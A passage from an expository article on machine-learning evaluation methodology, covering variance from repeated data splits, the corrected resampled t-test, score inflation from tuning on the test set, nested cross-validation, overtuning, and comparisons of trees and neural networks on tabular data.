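As $K$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches $\tau$, so reducing the variance below $\tau$ requires more data rather than more splits.

The size of $\tau$ is hard to estimate from one data set. Nadeau and Bengio get an approximate value by pretending that the loss on a test case depends only on the case and not on the rows used for training. Two scores are then related only through the test cases they have in common. If each split puts a share $t$ of the rows into the test set, two test sets have on average a share $t$ of their cases in common, and $\tau$ is about $t\sigma^2$. The variance of the average becomes

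$$\sigma^2\left(t + \frac{1-t}{K}\right)$$

With a 20% test share and ten splits, this is $0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28$, or 28% of the variance of a single split.

| Splits | Share of single-split variance left | Standard error if one split has 1.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.60 |
| 5 | 36% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 28% | 0.85 |
| 20 | 24% | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 20% | 0.71 |

If 500 test cases are 20% of the data, the whole data set has 2,500 rows. Testing one model on 2,500 fresh cases would also give the standard error of 0.71 points shown in the last row. Under this approximation, unlimited splitting only makes full use of every row as a test case. Most of the benefit comes from the first five or ten splits.

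In Bouthillier and colleagues' own formula for the ideal procedure, the variance has no such floor and falls to zero as the number of runs grows. This is because they are estimating the average over all possible splits of the data set they have, which enough runs will determine exactly. Nadeau and Bengio are estimating performance on new data from the same source, so their estimate also depends on which data happened to be sampled, and more runs on the same data set can't remove that uncertainty.

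### Why an ordinary t-test is overconfident

A researcher who compares two classifiers on $K$ splits gets $K$ differences. Because the splits overlap, these differences are correlated. A paired t-test that uses the number of splits in place of the number of data sets treats them as independent and divides their variance by $K$, which underestimates the true variance of their average.

The test also starts from a variance that is too small. It measures how much the differences scatter around their own average, and any luck common to all the splits shifts the average without adding to the scatter. With correlation $\rho = \tau/\sigma^2$, the scatter captures only $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Nadeau and Bengio's *corrected resampled t-test* compensates for both problems. It replaces $1/K$ by a larger factor:

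$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) s_d^2}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences, and $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ the sizes of the two parts. Under the same approximation as before, the added term is $\rho/(1-\rho)$, which is 0.25 with a 20% test share. For ten splits, the added term raises the factor from 0.10 to 0.35, so the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of 1.9. For 100 splits, it raises the factor from 0.01 to 0.26, and the standard error is too small by a factor of 5.1. Someone who uses the ordinary test can therefore make almost any difference significant by splitting the data often enough.

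A worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, uses 50 splits in which the test part is one ninth the size of the training part. The average difference is 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary test treats this as very strong evidence of a difference ($t = 4.42$, p = 0.000055), but the corrected test is inconclusive ($t = 1.73$, p = 0.091). In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), a study that predicts cognition from brain scans with 20 repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, the correction makes the standard errors about 4.8 times as large.

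In the conference version of their paper, Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction by simulation. They drew 500 samples of 300 rows each from a letter-recognition data set with 20,000 rows. On each sample they compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour method that they had weakened until it was no better than the tree. Any significant difference was therefore a false alarm, and they set the tests to allow a false-alarm rate of 10%. The ordinary test over 15 splits had a rate they call "ridiculously high", while the corrected test stayed at about 10%. An ordinary t-test on the cases of a single split also gave too many false alarms, because it does not account for the variation from the training rows.

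The correction is approximate. It makes the test too conservative if the real correlation between splits is lower than the approximation implies, and still allows too many false positives if the correlation is higher. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) describes a family of tests for which the correction overstates the variance with three or more folds. The ordinary t-test understates the variance whenever the correlation is positive. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no formula based on a single run of K-fold cross-validation can estimate the variance without bias for every kind of data.

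The corrected test also requires a large difference to reach significance. With a 20% test share and unlimited splits, the standard error is still half the standard deviation of the differences, so the average difference must be about as large as that standard deviation. Nadeau and Bengio found little extra power beyond 15 splits. Eve and colleagues report that a significance test within one cross-validation run misses many real differences at their sample sizes, and that more splits do not help. Repeated splitting can make an estimate more accurate even when it cannot prove which algorithm is better. These findings concern comparisons on one data set, whereas the Wilcoxon test in the 2014 contest treated each data set as one observation.

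### Measuring the benefit as extra test data

The approximation suggests that researchers can stop after about five or ten splits. Eve and colleagues checked this by measuring the *sample gain*, which is the size of the single test set that would give as precise a score as $K$ splits, divided by the size of the real test set.

Measuring the gain takes far more data than an ordinary study has, so the team started with large data sets and drew a small *study set* from each to represent the data a researcher would have. They split each study set repeatedly, trained a model on each split, and scored the model on both the small test part and a huge separate set that gave nearly its true error. The difference between the two scores is the error caused by the small test part. By repeating this with new study sets, they measured how much that error varied with one split and with many.

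Their simulations used an artificial task, predicting a number from five features, with 1,000 training rows, a 20% test share and 1,000 repetitions. The first row below is what Nadeau and Bengio's approximation implies, and the others are measurements:

| Learning algorithm | Gain after 10 splits | After 20 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the approximation | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Ridge regression | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
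| Extra trees | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network | 5.0 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Random features | 6.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

The approximation is almost exact for *ridge regression*, a linear model with penalized weights, and *extra trees*, a close relative of the random forest. The neural network and *random features*, a linear model on randomly generated transformations of the inputs, gain two to three times as much after 200 splits. Both draw new random values at every fit, so models from different splits make different mistakes on the same test case, and averaging cancels many of them. The approximation excludes this cancellation because it assumes that a case is equally hard for every model.

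The team then ran two real classification tasks. In the first, image networks classified small patches of lymph-node tissue by whether they contained cancer. The study set had 500 images, with 100 used for testing in each split. After 20 splits, the gains for four networks ranged from 7.6 to 11.1, although the network with a gain of 8.6 had learned very little. In the second, pretrained language models predicted star ratings from restaurant and shop reviews. With 1,000 training reviews, the gains after 20 splits were 6.1 for Qwen3-0.6B, 7.4 for BERT and 11.1 for XLM-RoBERTa.

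These real-data figures come from only 50 repetitions each. The 95% interval for a gain of 11.1 runs from 7.9 to 16.7, and the team's checks suggest that estimates from 50 repetitions tend to be 3% to 14% too high. The intervals after 20 splits all have lower ends above 4, so repeated splitting was clearly worthwhile.

A sample gain of 11 describes how much more precisely a researcher knows the average quality of the models actually trained, not how well that average represents models trained on other data. Because Eve and colleagues subtract each model's true error, the gain leaves out the variation in how good the models really are. A study set with unrepresentative rows can make every model trained on it worse, and resplitting the set will not reveal this. The covariance between raw scores, which includes this effect, was typically ten to a thousand times as large as the covariance that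 remained after the subtraction.

Eve and colleagues also compared new splits with the common practice of retraining on one fixed split. With 100 training rows and 20 runs either way, new splits gave a gain of 3.9 for ridge regression and 3.8 for extra trees, while the fixed split gave 1.0 for both, which means no gain. For the neural network, the gain was 6.7 with new splits and 2.1 with the fixed split. For random features, it was 9.3 with new splits and 2.3 with the fixed split. This fits Bouthillier and colleagues' finding that any number of new starting weights is worth at most about two complete runs.

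### When to stop splitting

Twenty splits cost twenty training runs, so it would help to know early whether they will pay off. Eve and colleagues propose a check after three splits, or five for a steadier reading. It uses the cases that were in the test part of two different splits. For each pair of splits, the researcher calculates the correlation between the two models' losses on those shared cases, then averages over the pairs and multiplies by the test share. The result is the *redundancy*, $\omega$, and the gain from $K$ splits is roughly

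$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\omega}$$

With a 20% test share, $\omega$ is at most 0.2. When $\omega$ is 0.2, the models fail on the same cases, and 20 splits give a gain of about 4.2. When $\omega$ is 0.05, the models mostly fail on different cases, and the gain is about 10.3.

The team fixed the design of a validation experiment in advance and ran it on 243 simulated combinations of task, noise level, training size and algorithm. No run whose redundancy after three splits was in the highest third reached a gain of 8 or more from 20 splits. Of the runs in the lowest third, about 34% reached a gain of at least 7. High redundancy is therefore a good reason to stop, but low redundancy only means that more splits may be worthwhile. The check works for measures that average over individual cases, such as accuracy, but not for AUC, which depends on pairs of cases. It can also rest on very little data,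 since two test sets that each contain 20% of a 500-case study set have only about 20 cases in common.

Many applied researchers do not cross-validate at all. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 220 systematic reviews of machine learning in health care, published between 2010 and 2023 and covering 10,963 studies. The reviewers recorded cross-validation for fewer than 14% of them. Some studies may have used it without the reviewers noting it, but health data sets are often small and refitting these models on a new split usually takes little computation.

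### The average and the share of wins

To decide which algorithm is better from many runs, Bouthillier and colleagues suggest estimating the *probability that A beats B*. The researcher runs both algorithms on the same series of splits, with everything else redrawn each time, and calculates the share of splits on which A scores higher. A counts as better if a confidence interval for that share lies wholly above 0.5, which guards against luck, and has an upper end above 0.75, which rules out differences too small to matter. If single runs follow a normal distribution and the two algorithms vary equally, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to an average lead of about one standard deviation of a single run.

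If A wins 36 of 50 runs, its share is 0.72, with an interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.84, so it passes. If it wins 300 of 500, the interval is about 0.56 to 0.64, and the lead is real but too small to count. The rule is fairly lenient with few runs, because a wide interval reaches 0.75 more easily. The intervals also assume that the runs are independent, which is wrong for splits of one data set if the claim is about new data.

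Bouthillier and colleagues simulated how often different rules go wrong, using the variances from their five tasks and 50 splits for the rules that need several runs:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one run of each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Compare averages, require a typical published gain | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability that A beats B, threshold 0.75 | about 5% | about 30% |

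The rule based on averages misses so much because its threshold is fixed at about two standard deviations of a single run, however many runs are averaged. A threshold that adapts to the number of runs, as in a t-test, would do better. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument against fixed thresholds than against averages.

Averages and shares of wins can disagree about which model is better. In Eve and colleagues' experiment with 3,000 training reviews, BERT had a slightly higher average accuracy than XLM-RoBERTa, but XLM-RoBERTa came out ahead in roughly 70% to 85% of single-split runs and might well be judged better on that basis. Its average was lower because it occasionally failed to learn. Someone who can spot a failed run and start again may still prefer it, but BERT may be preferable if training has to work unattended. A single split would usually have hidden the failures. Averaging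 20 splits put BERT first in 56% of the repetitions, compared with 24% for one split, which is a clear improvement but still not dependable.

### When a single test set is enough

With 50,000 test cases and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error is 0.16 points, so new splits can do little to reduce the noise from the test cases. A fixed test set also lets researchers compare a new method with older ones without rerunning the older ones. But a large, fixed test set does not remove the variation from the training rows and seeds, which reversed the order of the two algorithms in the toy table at the start. Researchers could reveal this variation by training the models repeatedly on different samples and testing them all on the same large test set.

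Some models take too much compute to train repeatedly. Eve and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B, their largest language model, only at the smaller of two training sizes because of the compute it required. For a model that takes weeks to train, 20 splits are not feasible. If a team can train a model only three or four times, Bouthillier and colleagues' results suggest varying the split, the starting weights and the order of the data in each run, rather than the starting weights alone.

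Resplitting is also unsuitable for evaluating one trained model, such as one that a hospital plans to install, because cross-validation would train other models and average their scores. The hospital should test the model on more patients and, if it is choosing between two models, compare them on the same patients. The same applies to a model that a company offers only through an online service, because users cannot retrain it. Bouthillier and colleagues say their framework does not cover such cases, where the test data are the only remaining source of variation.

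Random splits also require independent rows, so they can't be used when several rows describe the same patient or when the task is to predict the future. Neither a large test set nor many splits protects against the bias from choosing the best of many models by their test scores.

### Variation between people

Every run in these experiments used one team's code. If that team handles missing values in an unusual way, it does so in every split, so the spread between splits does not reveal the effect. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, measured the variation between people's implementations by giving one protocol to 127 people on a graduate machine-learning course. Each worked on three of 18 data sets and trained the same families of models with fixed hyperparameters. The protocol also fixed the random seed and a single 80/20 split, so everyone with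 the same data set should have got identical results.

Each participant trained the models on seven growing portions of the training data, from 1% to 100%, and Ding fitted the curve

$$\text{error}(N) = aN^{-b} + c$$

to the results. Here $N$ is the number of training rows, $c$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and the exponent $b$ describes how quickly the error falls towards it. There were 71 combinations of data set and model family with results from at least five people. In only 13 of them did everyone get the same exponent. On average, the standard deviation of $b$ between people was about 14% of its mean.

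Ding infers from what the protocol fixed that the spread came from choices it left open, such as how to prepare the data, turn categories into numbers and fill in missing values. The study did not vary those choices one at a time. Software may have contributed too. Bouthillier and colleagues found that results differed between versions of the same deep-learning library and between models of graphics processor. The spread was 30% or more in ten of the 71 combinations, and reached 72% for random forests on a diabetes data set. Ding thinks spreads of 30% or more are more likely to come from programming mistakes than from reasonable differences in interpretation.

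The 14% applies to a fitted exponent, not to accuracy. Because the exponent is estimated from seven points, small changes in the scores can change it a lot. The test errors also differed between people, most of all when there was little training data, and small differences remained with the full training set.

A researcher who runs two classifiers in the same code prepares the data the same way for both, although that preparation may suit one of them better. A score copied from another team's paper may come from data prepared differently. Ding recommends that researchers not claim a difference between two models' exponents from a single group's work unless it is at least about 15%.

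## Tuning on the test set

More splits make a score less noisy, but they do not correct a score that is too high on average. Trying many configurations on the same test cases and reporting the best one produces such a score, because part of the winner's lead is luck that will not carry over to new cases. Textbooks forbid this practice, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known projects that do it. For example, BERT's developers chose the language model's settings on the public part of a benchmark whose official test labels are secret, and reported scores on that same part.

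### The best of thirty scores

Suppose a researcher tries 30 configurations that all have a true accuracy of 85%, and scores each on its own 500 test cases. Each score then has a standard error of 1.6 points. Any single score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the researcher reports only the highest. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, point out that the best of $K$ such scores is too good unless all $K$ err in the unfavourable direction, so the probability that it is too good is

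$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{K}$$

That is 97% for five configurations and practically 100% for thirty.

If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of 30 is on average 2.04 standard errors above zero. The best score is therefore about 2.04 × 1.6 = 3.3 points too high, and the researcher reports roughly 88.3% for a method with 85% accuracy.

The same thing happens to scores on a validation set, where it does no harm as long as nobody reports them.

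Real configurations differ in quality, which makes the inflation smaller. If one is ten points better than all the others, it scores highest regardless of luck, so its score is correct on average.

### Why shared test cases reduce the inflation

In practice, researchers score all the configurations on the same test cases. An easy test set raises every score together, so only the luck that differs between configurations affects the choice. If the errors of any two configurations have correlation $\rho$, the best of $T$ equally good ones is too high by

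$$m_T\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

on average, where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one score and $m_T$ is the expected largest of $T$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With $\sigma$ = 1.6 points, the inflation in points is:

| Configurations tried | Independent errors | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
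| 100 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The middle column is realistic for image classifiers. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If 62% corresponds to a correlation of 0 and 100% to a correlation of 1, the correlation is roughly (85 − 62)/(100 − 62) = 0.6. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among configurations from a random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10, another image dataset.

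The table assumes that the researcher fixed the list of configurations in advance. Using earlier test scores to decide what to try next can produce larger errors. Mania and colleagues give the usual theoretical limits on the error for $k$ models and $n$ test cases, which are of the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ for a fixed list and $\sqrt{k/n}$ for the worst adaptive strategy. For 1,000 models and 50,000 test cases, ignoring constants, these are about 1 and 14 percentage points. No error close to 14 points from such reuse has turned up on the popular image benchmarks. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, accuracies fell, but the models that led on the old test sets generally led on the new ones.

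### Nested cross-validation

A data set of a few dozen patients may be too small to set aside a separate test set, so researchers often choose a configuration by cross-validation and report its cross-validation score. That score is the best of many, so it tends to be too high, as does a test score used for tuning.

Varma and Simon measured the bias this causes on data with nothing to learn. They generated data sets of 40 cases, 20 in each class, with 6,000 features of pure noise, so no classifier could have a true error rate below 50%. They tuned two classifiers by cross-validation. The estimated error of the best configuration averaged 37.8% for *shrunken centroids*, which assigns a case to the class with the nearest average, and 41.7% for a support vector machine. On 18.5% of the data sets, the estimate for shrunken centroids was below 30%.

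The remedy is *nested cross-validation*, which puts the tuning inside each split. With 1,000 rows, 30 configurations and five folds at both levels, it works like this:

1. Set aside 200 rows as the outer test part.
2. Score all 30 configurations by five-fold cross-validation on the other 800 rows, and choose the best.
3. Train the chosen configuration on all 800 rows and score it once on the 200.
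4. Repeat with each of the other four fifths as the test part, and average the five scores.

This takes 5 × (30 × 5 + 1) = 755 training runs, compared with 150 for ordinary tuning. The five rounds may choose five different configurations, so the average score measures the whole procedure of tuning and training rather than any one configuration. The researcher tunes once more on all 1,000 rows to get a model to use.

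In Varma and Simon's noise experiment, the nested estimate of the error for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, about four points above chance. They attribute the difference to training on 39 cases instead of 40. But more cases cannot help on pure noise. A likelier reason is that leaving out one case leaves its class with 19 training cases and the other class with 20, which tilts the prediction toward the other class. On data with a real difference between the classes, the nested estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%.

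According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone had defined the same procedure under another name before Varma and Simon, whose contribution was to show how large the bias can be. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) extended the warning to comparisons of learning algorithms. They found that the effects of overfitting during tuning were often as large as the differences between algorithms, and that some common, seemingly harmless evaluation procedures were biased. They concluded that researchers must tune afresh for each new training sample. The 2014 comparison of 179 classifiers did not follow this rule on most of its data sets.

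Nested cross-validation corrects for the choice among configurations but not for a later choice among methods. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* treats the two choices as separate sources of bias and warns against reporting only the best of 124 classifier variants. If someone runs nested cross-validation for ten methods and reports only the best score, that score tends to be too optimistic because it was selected from ten noisy estimates.

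### Inflation in 36,000 trained models

Fregonara and colleagues measured what happens when researchers tune neural networks on the test set, using five benchmarks. Two are image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, which turns handwritten digits into short signals. The other three are language tasks from the GLUE collection: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). They tested eight architectures on each benchmark. Those for MNIST-1D were simple networks with 1,285 to 195,910 parameters, and those for GLUE were pretrained language models, including BERT.

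One run for one architecture had four steps:

1. Draw a training set by the out-of-sample bootstrap, and divide the leftover cases equally into a validation set and a test set.
2. Draw 30 random configurations of hyperparameters such as the learning rate, each with its own random seed.
3. Train a model with each configuration, and score it on both sets.
4. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score, and subtract the first model's test score from the second's.

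The team did 30 such runs for each architecture, training 8 × 30 × 30 = 7,200 models per benchmark and 36,000 in all. Both selection methods chose from the same 30 trained models, so only the selection method could cause a difference. The validation and test sets were also the same size, so neither should lead to better models on average. The difference in test scores therefore estimates how much tuning on the test set inflates the score.

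The last column below is a calculation from the formula above, for 30 equally good configurations with independent errors:

| Benchmark | Test cases | Average inflation (points) | Range over eight architectures | Calculated for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72–1.56 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.5 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26–2.81 | 4.2 |
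| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99–1.58 | 2.7 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20–0.85 | 1.8 |

The measured inflation is between a quarter and a half of the calculated value, as expected when configurations share test cases and differ in quality. The inflation was exactly zero in 41% of the MNIST-1D runs and 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because selecting on the validation set or the test set gave the same model. Only 13% of the MRPC runs had zero inflation.

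Fregonara and colleagues also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images collected in the same way as the originals. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%. Tuning on the test set had raised the reported score with almost no effect on how well the models classified new images.

For 35 of the 40 architecture-benchmark pairs, the inflation was smaller than the standard deviation of the validation-tuned score between runs. Fregonara and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is mild. That is fair for a single run, but averaging more runs reduces the noise without reducing the inflation. For example, averaging 30 runs of DistilBERT on RTE would reduce the standard deviation from 2.25 points to about 0.4, while the inflation would remain 2.81 points.

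### One test-tuned model or eight

Inflation of a point or two matters most when only some of the methods benefit from it. Fregonara and colleagues ranked the eight architectures by their average validation-tuned scores, then switched one architecture at a time to its test-tuned score while the other seven kept their validation-tuned scores. In 18 of the 40 cases, the switched architecture overtook at least one rival. When all eight used test-tuned scores, only 2 of the 40 moved up in the ranking.

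Three models on RTE show the difference:

| Model | Validation-tuned | Test-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 68.53% | 70.45% |
| ALBERT | 68.35% | 70.03% |
| BERT | 67.85% | 69.60% |

If a researcher tunes only BERT on the test set, its 69.60% beats the scores the other two models get without test-set tuning, and it moves from fifth to third among the eight. If the researcher tunes all three this way, BERT is again last of the three.

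The two remaining changes in rank, on MRPC and CoLA, were swaps between architectures ranked next to each other. Their averages without test-set tuning differed by 0.30 and 0.14 points, which is well within the noise between runs. The best architecture was the same on all five benchmarks.

These rankings use averages over 30 runs, but few researchers do that many. In a single run, tuning every model on the test set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models, depending on the benchmark. However, 2.5 to 7.2 pairs changed order between two runs tuned without the test set, so noise from the split and the seeds changed the ranking more than test-set tuning did.

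The CIFAR-10 result cannot show that tuning every architecture on the test set is safe, because the ranking hardly changed even when only one was tuned that way. Just one of the eight architectures changed places, since most of the gaps between them were larger than the tiny inflation from tuning.

The experiment also used a mild form of test-set tuning. Random search does not use earlier scores to choose the next configuration, so it cannot adapt to the quirks of a test set as a person or an adaptive search program could. Thirty configurations is also a small search. The team tried 100 for only one network, on a larger MNIST-1D test set, and the inflation stayed small compared with the noise. All the models were neural networks for images or text, so the results may not hold for boosted trees or support vector machines on small tables. Inflation is also more likely to differ between different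 kinds of algorithm than between eight similar networks.

### When honest tuning makes a model worse

A researcher who never touches the test set can still overfit the validation set. The reported test score is then unbiased, but the model is worse than one the search had already found. Cawley and Talbot showed this by averaging results across a thousand artificial data sets with 64 training cases each. The cross-validation error kept falling throughout the search, but the true error was lowest after 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

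Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this *overtuning* and measured how common it is. During a search, the configuration with the best validation score so far changes from time to time. Let $e_1$ be the test error of the first configuration or default, $e_{\text{final}}$ that of the last leader, and $e_{\min}$ the lowest test error of any leader along the way. The relative overtuning is

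$$\frac{e_{\text{final}} - e_{\min}}{e_1 - e_{\min}}$$

If the default settings have an error of 20%, a configuration that leads later in the search has 15%, and the final choice has 16%, the search has lost a fifth of its gain, a value of 0.2. If the final choice has an error of 21% instead, the value is 1.2, and the researcher would have done better to keep the default. Schneider and colleagues call any value above 1 severe.

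In the published search records of seven studies, about 60% of the searches had no overtuning by this measure, 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain, and about 10% had severe overtuning. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no leader improved on the default by more than 0.001, so the ratio would be undefined or unstable. Some of those searches may have ended worse than the default, so the true share of harmful searches could be higher or lower than 10%. The ratio can also make a trivial loss look severe. For example, a search that gains 0.2 points and then loses 0.3 scores 1.5.

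To find out what drives overtuning, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on data sets with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 rows. Their statistical models imply the following changes compared with a single 80/20 split or with 500 rows:

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning, where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Five random 80/20 splits | −23% | −27% |
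| Five-fold cross-validation | −25% | −27% |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | −38% | −39% |
| 1,000 rows instead of 500 | −24% | −12% |
| 5,000 rows instead of 500 | −47% | −34% |

Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times reduces the odds of overtuning somewhat less than having ten times as many rows, and it takes 25 training runs per configuration instead of the one needed for a single split. Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect levelled off. Two search programs that use earlier scores to choose new configurations overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost less performance when they did.

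Overtuning can affect a comparison because some algorithms are more prone to it. The odds of overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost as for elastic net, and nearly four times as high for XGBoost. A study that tunes every method on one small validation set may therefore put boosted trees at a disadvantage, even if it treats all methods alike and reports honest test scores. The amount of overtuning is harder to compare because it is expressed as a ratio to the gain from tuning, which is small for CatBoost because its defaults are already good, so its ratio is large.

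### Test-tuned models on drug-discovery leaderboards

Leaderboards with public test labels make it easy to tune one entry on the test set while its competitors stay unchanged. Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, tried this on 22 leaderboards that rank models by how well they predict what a drug does in the body, such as whether it enters the brain or damages the liver. They built two versions of their own gradient-boosted tree models, choosing the features and hyperparameters by cross-validation on the training data for one version and by using the test data for the other.

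The models tuned without the test set reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards. The models tuned on the test set reached the top three on 10 and came first on 5. On the leaderboard for liver damage, tuning on the test set raised the AUC from 0.860 to 0.942 and the rank from 16th to 2nd. On the leaderboard for predicting whether a compound causes mutations, it raised the rank from 10th to 1st.

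These gains are much larger than those in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, probably because the search was more thorough. Koleiev and colleagues added groups of features one at a time, keeping those that helped, and then used a search program that learns from earlier scores. Still, the rank did not improve on seven of the leaderboards. Three of the established models each appeared in the top three on 13 to 17 leaderboards, more often than the test-tuned models did, so tuning on one test set at a time is unlikely to explain their success.

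The audit also found the fault in two real entries by the same developer. Before tuning, their code called the wrong function, which randomly split the full data set again and put some official test molecules in the validation set. After Koleiev and colleagues corrected the split, one entry fell from first to third on its leaderboard, and the other fell from second to eighth on a different leaderboard. The final training code was correct, so checking only that code would not have revealed the problem.

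### Tuned prompts against default prompts

Researchers who test language models often tune the prompt, the instructions that go with each question, instead of the model, and then compare the tuned prompt with the default. The tuned prompt's score is optimistic because it is the best of several, whereas the default is a single fixed prompt, so its score has no selection bias. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this optimism the winner's curse and propose a correction called SIREN.

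SIREN starts after the search has produced a shortlist of prompts. It randomly splits a separate pool of questions in half, uses the scores on one half to set a weight for each prompt, and calculates a weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. SIREN repeats this for ten splits, averages the results and calculates a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in the weights.

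The team tested 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with two search programs and four budgets, which gives 176 comparisons with the default prompt. They checked four ways of reporting the tuned score against a reference value:

| Reported score | Correct verdicts on tuned against default | Average difference from the reference (points) |
|---|---|---|
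| Best prompt's score on all questions | 109 of 176 | +1.01 to +3.06 |
| Best prompt on one half, scored on the other | 121 of 176 | −0.37 to +1.73 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 135 of 176 | +0.08 to +2.25 |
| SIREN | 167 of 176 | −0.20 to +0.08 |

SIREN's advantage is smaller than it looks, because the reference uses SIREN's own weights. A prompt with score $s$, between 0 and 1, gets a weight proportional to $e^{s}$, so two prompts scoring 0.30 and 0.25 get weights of 51% and 49%. SIREN and the reference are therefore both close to the plain average of the shortlist, whereas most people would use the best prompt on it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference in the other rows comes from this change of rule rather than from optimism.

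Comparing the first and third rows gives a better estimate of the optimism, because both show the score of a single prompt chosen as the best, but only the third is measured on fresh questions. In the four combinations of subject and search program, the first row was higher by 0.7 to 0.9 points. This difference slightly overstates the optimism, since a choice based on half of the questions will sometimes miss the best prompt.

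The rule can also determine the verdict on whether tuning helped. For the model Yi-1.5 on mathematics, with one of the search programs and the second-smallest budget, the default prompt scored 0.196. The best tuned prompt scored 0.214 on all questions and 0.211 on fresh ones, so tuning seems to have helped someone who uses that prompt. But the reference was 0.193, below the default prompt's score, so the table counts the verdict that tuning helped as wrong.

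### Equal and unequal inflation

On average, a test-tuned score is the true quality $q$ plus an inflation $b$. A worse method A comes out ahead of a better method B if

$$b_A - b_B > q_B - q_A$$

On MRPC, ELECTRA was 0.30 points worse than MobileBERT, but its inflation was 0.33 points larger (1.58 against 1.25), so the two swapped places. On RTE, DistilBERT had by far the largest inflation but stayed last because it was almost six points behind the next model.

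Tuning on the test set inflates scores almost equally when the methods are similar and share a test set, a search method and a budget, as in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment. It then threatens only close rankings, which noise would make unreliable anyway. A larger test set also reduces the inflation, which shrinks with the standard error, so a hundred times as many cases make it ten times smaller.

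The inflation is unequal if a researcher tunes a new method on the test set but runs its competitors at default settings or copies their published scores, obtained without such tuning. Unequal tuning budgets have a similar but milder effect. With a standard error of 1.6 points and a correlation of 0.6, a method with 1,000 configurations gains 1.7 points over an equally good one with ten, even if the researcher tunes both on the test set.

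Even if tuning on the test set inflates every method's score equally, it is still a problem for anyone who relies on the score itself, such as a hospital that will install a classifier only if it is at least 85% accurate. Fregonara and colleagues do not want test-set tuning to become normal, but they ask researchers who do it to disclose it so that readers can compare test-tuned results with one another. Readers would also need to know how many configurations the researchers tried for each method.

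## Trees, neural networks and pretrained models on tabular data

For about two decades, boosted trees were the strongest method for tabular data, even after neural networks had become the standard for images and text. From 2021 on, researchers disputed whether networks had caught up. Their conclusions kept changing, partly because the networks improved and partly because each study tuned its models, split its data and combined its models differently. Pretrained models have since outperformed both boosted trees and these earlier networks.

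### Five studies from 2021 to 2023

*Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Gorishniy et al., 2021) introduced a new network for tables and found no overall winner between networks and boosted trees. In *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, Kadra et al. (2021) trained a plain network with a combination of techniques against overfitting, selected from 13 and tuned for each data set. This network beat both specialized networks and XGBoost.

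Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Tabular Data: Deep Learning Is Not All You Need*. They compared XGBoost with four specialized networks, mostly on data sets from the papers that had introduced those networks, and XGBoost usually performed better. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022) also found that trees performed better. McElfresh and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, concluded that the choice between networks and trees often matters less than lightly tuning the trees.

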